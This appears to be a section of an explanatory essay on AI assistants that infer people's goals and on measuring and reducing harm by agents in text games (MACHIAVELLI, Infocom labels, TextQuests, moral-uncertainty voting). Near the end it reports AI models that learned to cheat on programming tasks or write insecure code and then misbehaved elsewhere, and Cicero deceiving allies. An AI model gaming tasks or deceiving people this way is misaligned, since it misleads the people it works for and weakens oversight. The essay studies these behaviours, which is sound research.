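Partners in the building study could communicate only by building, but people playing together usually talk. Their requests are often ambiguous unless the listener also watches what they do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built for this situation. In the main test, a player wants one of four gems behind locked doors and may ask for "the red key" when there are three.

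CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them, carries out her part, and mentions some of the assistant's. For each possible goal $g$, it works out such plans and asks how well they explain the evidence. In simplified form,

$$P(g \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g)\, P(\text{her actions} \mid g)\, P(\text{her words} \mid g)$$

A language model estimates how likely somebody with a given plan would be to use those words.

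Suppose her request has a probability of 0.4 if she wants gem 1 or 2 and 0.1 if she wants gem 3 or 4. Her steps so far have a probability of 0.6 if she wants gem 1 or 3 and 0.2 otherwise. The probability that she wants gem 1 is then 40% given the request alone, 37.5% given the steps alone, and 60% given both.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. Otherwise, if CLIPS had stood still so far, it would treat its inaction as part of the player's plan and conclude that she must want a gem she can reach without help.

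CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible. When a player asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want.

| Who inferred the goal | Probability given to the right gem |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| Human raters | 0.67 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

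These averages cover 30 puzzles, and guessing would give 0.25. No method could reach 1, because the evidence in some puzzles fits several gems. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models. The average goal judgements of the 100 human raters correlated at 0.93 with those of CLIPS. In a simulated household, with tasks such as setting a table, CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for inference from words alone.

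CLIPS does this by checking every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems but not with $10^{400}$ possible houses. The partner it helped was a cooperative program. CLIPS also can't ask questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note people usually do when confused.

### Partners who haven't made up their minds

All these assistants try to infer a goal that the player has before the game starts. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual inference can fail when people are still learning what they like. For example, a player who picks an unfamiliar block may just be curious about it, and an assistant that treats her choice as a preference will bring her more of them.

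In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) redefine the game so that the person has a set of goals that can grow and shrink, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has met. A shopper might begin by wanting cake ingredients, then settle on a vanilla cake for 12 people and add that it should be dairy-free.

The GOOD method keeps several possible sets of goals, written as ordinary sentences. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets and removes unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, picks the one in each pair that better fits the conversation, and scores each set by its share of wins. A set with eight points for wins and two for losses scores 0.8. The assistant acts on sets that score high with little uncertainty and can ask about the others.

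Ma and colleagues report that in shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. Language models simulated the users and did much of the judging, with human ratings as a check. The researchers don't claim that the method finds the best strategy.

Any such assistant still has to decide when it is sure enough to act. *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers in a small construction game, reports that an assistant has little left to help with if it guesses late and creates work to undo if it guesses wrong early. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises an earlier robot assistant for settling on a single hypothesis instead of keeping several and refining them. GOOD keeps several, but it gets its evidence from conversation, so a building partner who lays a row of stone without speaking would give it very little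 evidence.

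## What should an agent pursue when a game rewards wrongdoing?

In a story game that gives ten points for betraying a companion, the agent can see what earns points, unlike an assistant in a building game, which has to find out what its partner wants. Someone still has to decide whether the agent should pursue those points, and the decision depends on how the wrongdoing enters the game. Sometimes the game awards points for harm, as in the Infocom text adventure that rewards the player for killing a lizard. Sometimes the story poses a dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether to push one man in front of a trolley to save ten others. In Diplomacy or Werewolf, lying is a legal move that everybody accepts by playing.

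### How students labelled 25 text adventures

Measuring harm separately from points requires someone to label the harm. For the 25 Infocom adventures, Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students learn ZIL, Infocom's programming language. The students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, they cover any action an agent tries, including ones no human player would think of.

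Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students marked an event if it mattered under at least one of five traditions: law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality and utilitarianism. They didn't have to decide which tradition is right, but they marked at least as many events as they would have under any single tradition.

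An agent's harm score is the sum of the degrees of its harmful actions towards others. This is a little crude because the degrees only rank harms, yet adding them makes three attempted thefts as bad as a murder.

The labels also show that the games often score actions without regard to harm, rather than rewarding it. In one scene, the agent can help a victim, fail to help, steal from him or destroy evidence, and it earns zero points in every case. Elsewhere, the player loses as many points for ruffling leaves as for torture.

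### The price of a harm

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each harm. Suppose one route through a story earns 10 points but involves two harms, and a harmless route earns 6. The agent prefers the harmless route when

$$10 - 2\lambda < 6, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 2$$

The agent takes the harmful route when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1.9 and the route is worth 6.2, but not when $\lambda$ is 2.1 and the route is worth 5.8. The harms are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weight makes the moral judgement about how many points would justify a harm. The effect of a given weight also depends on the game's scoring, since a penalty of 2 is heavy if the whole game is worth 10 points and trivial if it is worth several hundred.

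Another remedy is to filter the agent's actions. Hendrycks and colleagues' agent estimates the return $Q(c,a)$ of each action $a$ in its current situation $c$ and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Before it picks, a language model reads the action as a short sentence, such as "I kill the lizard.", and gives it an immorality score $f(a)$. The software then adjusts the estimate:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

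The last factor is 1 if the score is above a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 10$, this effectively bans such actions. The ban works from the start of training, so the agent doesn't have to commit a murder to learn to avoid it. But the filter depends only on the wording of the action. "I turn the wheel" would pass even if the wheel floods a room with people in it, whereas a penalty applied after the action can depend on the flood.

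The researchers tried both remedies, once with the language model's judgements and once with the students' labels. The reward penalty was 0.5 per immoral action.

| Player | Harm per attempt | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained for points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, language model's judgements | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, language model's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% |
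| Reward penalty, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100% |

The filter with the language model cut harm by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its figures.) When the filter used the students' labels instead, it removed nearly all harm, so the weak point was the language model's ability to recognise harm. The model had correctly answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions.

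Neither remedy lowered scores much, but these agents scored few points to begin with. They got stuck early and so seldom faced a puzzle that can only be solved by doing something bad. The experts' walkthroughs, which include few unnecessary harms, still have a harm score of 14.12. Much of the harm done by the agent trained for points was unnecessary, since it did about six times as much harm as the experts for each percentage point of progress. The experiment shows that an agent can avoid unnecessary harm without losing many points, but not how much of a game a well-behaved agent would have to leave unfinished.

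### Half a million scenes

Agents get further in MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player picks from a list of options instead of typing commands. The games contain 572,322 scenes, and labelling that many by hand would have taken too long, so Pan and colleagues used a language model, which they found more accurate than human annotators. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used for scoring as the combined judgements of a set of experts.

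The labels cover three kinds of conduct. Ethical violations include killing, stealing and deception. Disutility means making other characters worse off. Power-seeking is the sum of the agent's gains in physical energy, money, social influence and effect on others' well-being, so an agent that takes an honest, well-paid job presumably counts as seeking power.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared their points-only agents with agents trained with a harm penalty, and also added a filter to the points-only agents after training. For each possible action $a$, the filtered agent mixes two probabilities:

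$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{points}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{ethics}}(a)$$

The first comes from the trained agent and the second from a classifier that detects one kind of violation. Suppose the agent would betray its companion with probability 0.9 and the classifier's figure is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent betrays the companion 55% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.8$, 34% of the time.

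| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Filter at half weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Filter alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 |

Adding a penalty during training eliminated about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the score by only two points. The filter reduced violations slightly more but lost nearly half the points, so its main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the agent. The two LLaMA results provide little evidence about ethical instructions, because this small model from 2023 hardly played better than chance.

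The filters reduced single harms much more than the total. A filter against killing cut killing from 162 to 50 on the same scale, but on average an agent with one such filter still committed 95% as many violations as random play. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the stories often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. A designer who filters out one harm may therefore have to accept more of another.

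The filter can also be set to favour violations. When the researchers did this, agents trained with the harm penalty went back to killing and deceiving almost as much as agents trained only for points.

### What newer models do

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's language models on the Infocom games and reused the students' labels. Each model had up to 500 steps and could return to any earlier moment, as people do with saved games. *TextQuests* measured progress by the checkpoints a player must pass to finish the story, because the games' own points often reward exploring. In some runs, the models also had Infocom's official hint booklets.

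| Model | Progress | Progress with hints | Harm | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |

Grok 4 and o3 got equally far, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm. With hints, o3 got twice as far as it did without them and did slightly less harm, so the amount of harm did not depend only on progress. However, each model played only one run per setting, so small gaps may be due to chance. The harm totals also include every harmful action a model takes, apparently even those it undoes by returning to an earlier save.

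Story games remain among the tests for the stronger models released since then. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a dashboard that ranks frontier models partly by their scores on MACHIAVELLI and for harm in *TextQuests*. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average when the newsletter came out, at 33.6. But that average includes tests that aren't games, such as one that measures overconfidence on exam questions, so it doesn't show how the model behaved in the stories.

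Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use MACHIAVELLI to test a way of setting the penalty weight automatically. Their agent pays a penalty when a group of overseers rates its action very differently from a cautious default. After each step, the software changes the weight on this penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the step was a violation and 0 if not, $\eta$ is the size of the adjustments, and $\alpha$ is now the rate of violations the designer will accept. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one violation raises the weight by as much as 19 clean steps lower it. Overman and Bayati report substantially fewer violations, at rates close to the target, with reward preserved. The designer still makes a moral judgement in choosing $\alpha$, because a 5% violation rate is far more serious for murder than for trespassing.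 The method also needs a signal after each step showing whether it was a violation, which the labels provide in MACHIAVELLI.

### When ethical theories disagree

A penalty works only if the designer knows which actions are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers a designer who finds several ethical theories plausible. She gives each theory $i$ a credence $C_i$, her degree of belief that it is right, and the credences add up to 1.

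In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to hit ten people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley onto a track where it will hit two, or push a large man onto the rails, which harms him but stops the trolley. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, here counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing the man as much worse than throwing the switch.

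| Theory | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

An agent could weight each theory's numbers by its credence in that theory and add them, but the two theories have no common unit, so its choice would depend on the scale used for each. With credences of one half, pushing scores −2.5, switching −1.5 and doing nothing −5, so the agent switches. A deontologist could express the same preferences as −400, −100 and 0. The totals would then be −200.5, −51 and −5, and the agent would do nothing.

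Ecoffet and Lehman propose two ways around this problem of scale, without arguing that either is best. One of them, variance voting, measures each option against the theory's own average $\mu_i$ and divides by the theory's spread $\sigma_i$ (its standard deviation):

$$\text{vote}_i(a) = C_i\, \frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$Q_i(a)$ is the theory's value for action $a$, including what follows from it. For a single choice, this works out as follows.

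| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total with equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%, and multiplying either theory's numbers by 100 no longer changes the result. Switching is neither theory's top-ranked option, but it is acceptable under both. In the full method, the spread is an average over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake according to that theory.

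Their other method is Nash voting, in which each theory casts votes tactically from a budget. In this dilemma, each theory casts all its votes for its favourite option, so a credence of 51% is enough to win outright and the agent never switches.

Variance voting has its own flaw, because adding an option that no theory recommends can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can let a trolley hit ten people or switch it so that it hits one, and the designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism. With only these two options, the agent switches. If it also has a doomsday button, which utilitarianism rates at −300 and deontology at −10, it does nothing. The −300 stretches the spread of utilitarianism's scores so much that the nine lives saved by switching hardly count. The same could happen in a story game if a writer added a monstrous third option to two serious ones.

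Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that a voting rule that doesn't rely on chance can't both ignore irrelevant options and respect every unanimous preference, unless one theory always gets its way. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their rules only in tiny grid worlds, where they wrote the tables themselves. They suggest adding such tables to existing video games, but somebody would still have to choose the credences and decide how bad a deontologist thinks a push is.

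### When lying is a legal move

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the others try to find them by talking. A wolf who truthfully answers "Are you a wolf?" has lost. A filter that blocks deception would make an agent useless as a wolf, and any scheme that labels deception would count its best moves as violations.

Most people don't think the wolf in a game of Werewolf does anything wrong by denying its role, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Thomas Carson argues that to lie is to say something false while guaranteeing that it is true. Werewolf players don't guarantee that their denials are true, so on his account the wolf isn't lying. A simpler explanation is that all the players consented to being deceived and have the same right to deceive in another round.

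Both explanations also limit the permission to the people who agreed to play and to what they say about the game. A wolf who claims that another player's car is on fire in order to look at her card exceeds that permission, as does a Diplomacy player who promises real money for an alliance and doesn't pay. A newcomer who thinks that Diplomacy promises are binding has barely agreed to be deceived. An agent therefore needs to know who is playing, which statements belong to the game and when the game is over, none of which is recorded in the score.

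A lie that the rules allow can also be a bad move, because a Diplomacy player known for breaking promises won't find many allies. Meta tried to make its Diplomacy agent Cicero largely honest, although critics later pointed to games in which it had deceived its allies.

### Can an act in a game be wrong at all?

Killing a fictional lizard harms no real animal, so one might object that the labels measure nothing that matters. Matt McCormick considered this objection for human players in *Is it wrong to play violent video games?* (2001). He found it hard to condemn such games for their consequences, since people accept other pastimes that carry some risk to others. He thought Aristotle offered a better argument. What people practise shapes their character, so someone who enjoys simulated cruelty may damage her own character even if nobody else suffers.

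Morgan Luck's "gamer's dilemma" (2009) made the whole question harder to dismiss. Most people accept murder in a video game but not the sexual abuse of a child, although both are equally fictional. If "it's only a game" excuses the first, it should also excuse the second. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say what else can make an act in a game wrong. Philosophers have since proposed various answers, including what the act expresses about real victims, but they haven't agreed on one.

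The argument from character applies especially well to learning agents. It is uncertain whether playing makes a person crueller, but training an agent on points means making the rewarded actions more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that future agents will train on large collections of games and keep the habits that the games reward. Their concern does not rely on any claim about the creatures in the games.

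Other critics accept the project but ask whose morals the labels reflect. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that moral norms differ between cultures and change over time, and they strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems. They add that others can keep the marked scenes and judge them by different standards. Disagreement among annotators causes a subtler problem for Mujtaba and colleagues' filters. The researchers excluded examples without a consensus from the training data, so the filters learned from the clear cases, and their average accuracy of 88.8% is weak evidence of how they would handle a dilemma.

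### From the story to the world

It is still unclear whether conduct in a story predicts conduct outside it. In people, the link seems weak at most. In 2018, Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 studies of young people and found that those who played violent games later became slightly more physically aggressive. A year later, Przybylski and Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour among about 1,000 British teenagers.

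Language models that learn bad conduct in one setting can behave badly in others, although the best-known experiments used code instead of games. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that humans should be enslaved by AI. When the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, the same code had no such effect. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse elsewhere. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks greatly reduced the bad behavior elsewhere.

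Both results suggest that a model learns something about the kind of situation it is in, as well as what to do. If so, an agent trained to lie in Werewolf, where it knows that lying is allowed, may be safer than one that discovers on its own that betraying a companion earns points. Neither experiment tested this in a game.

Low harm in a story is also weak evidence of good conduct outside it. *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing the safeguards around language models, uses MACHIAVELLI as one source of examples but says that the games aren't meant to be a realistic setting for harm by a language model. Half of the 200 playthroughs in BELLS came from models prompted towards unethical play. A model that plays a villain on request may only be following instructions, and a model may refuse to rob a fictional shop because the story looks like an ethics test. Researchers could check this directly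 by giving the same models similar chances to do wrong in stories and in ordinary work, such as a chance to hide a mistake from a client, and seeing whether the models that behave worst in the stories also behave worst at work.
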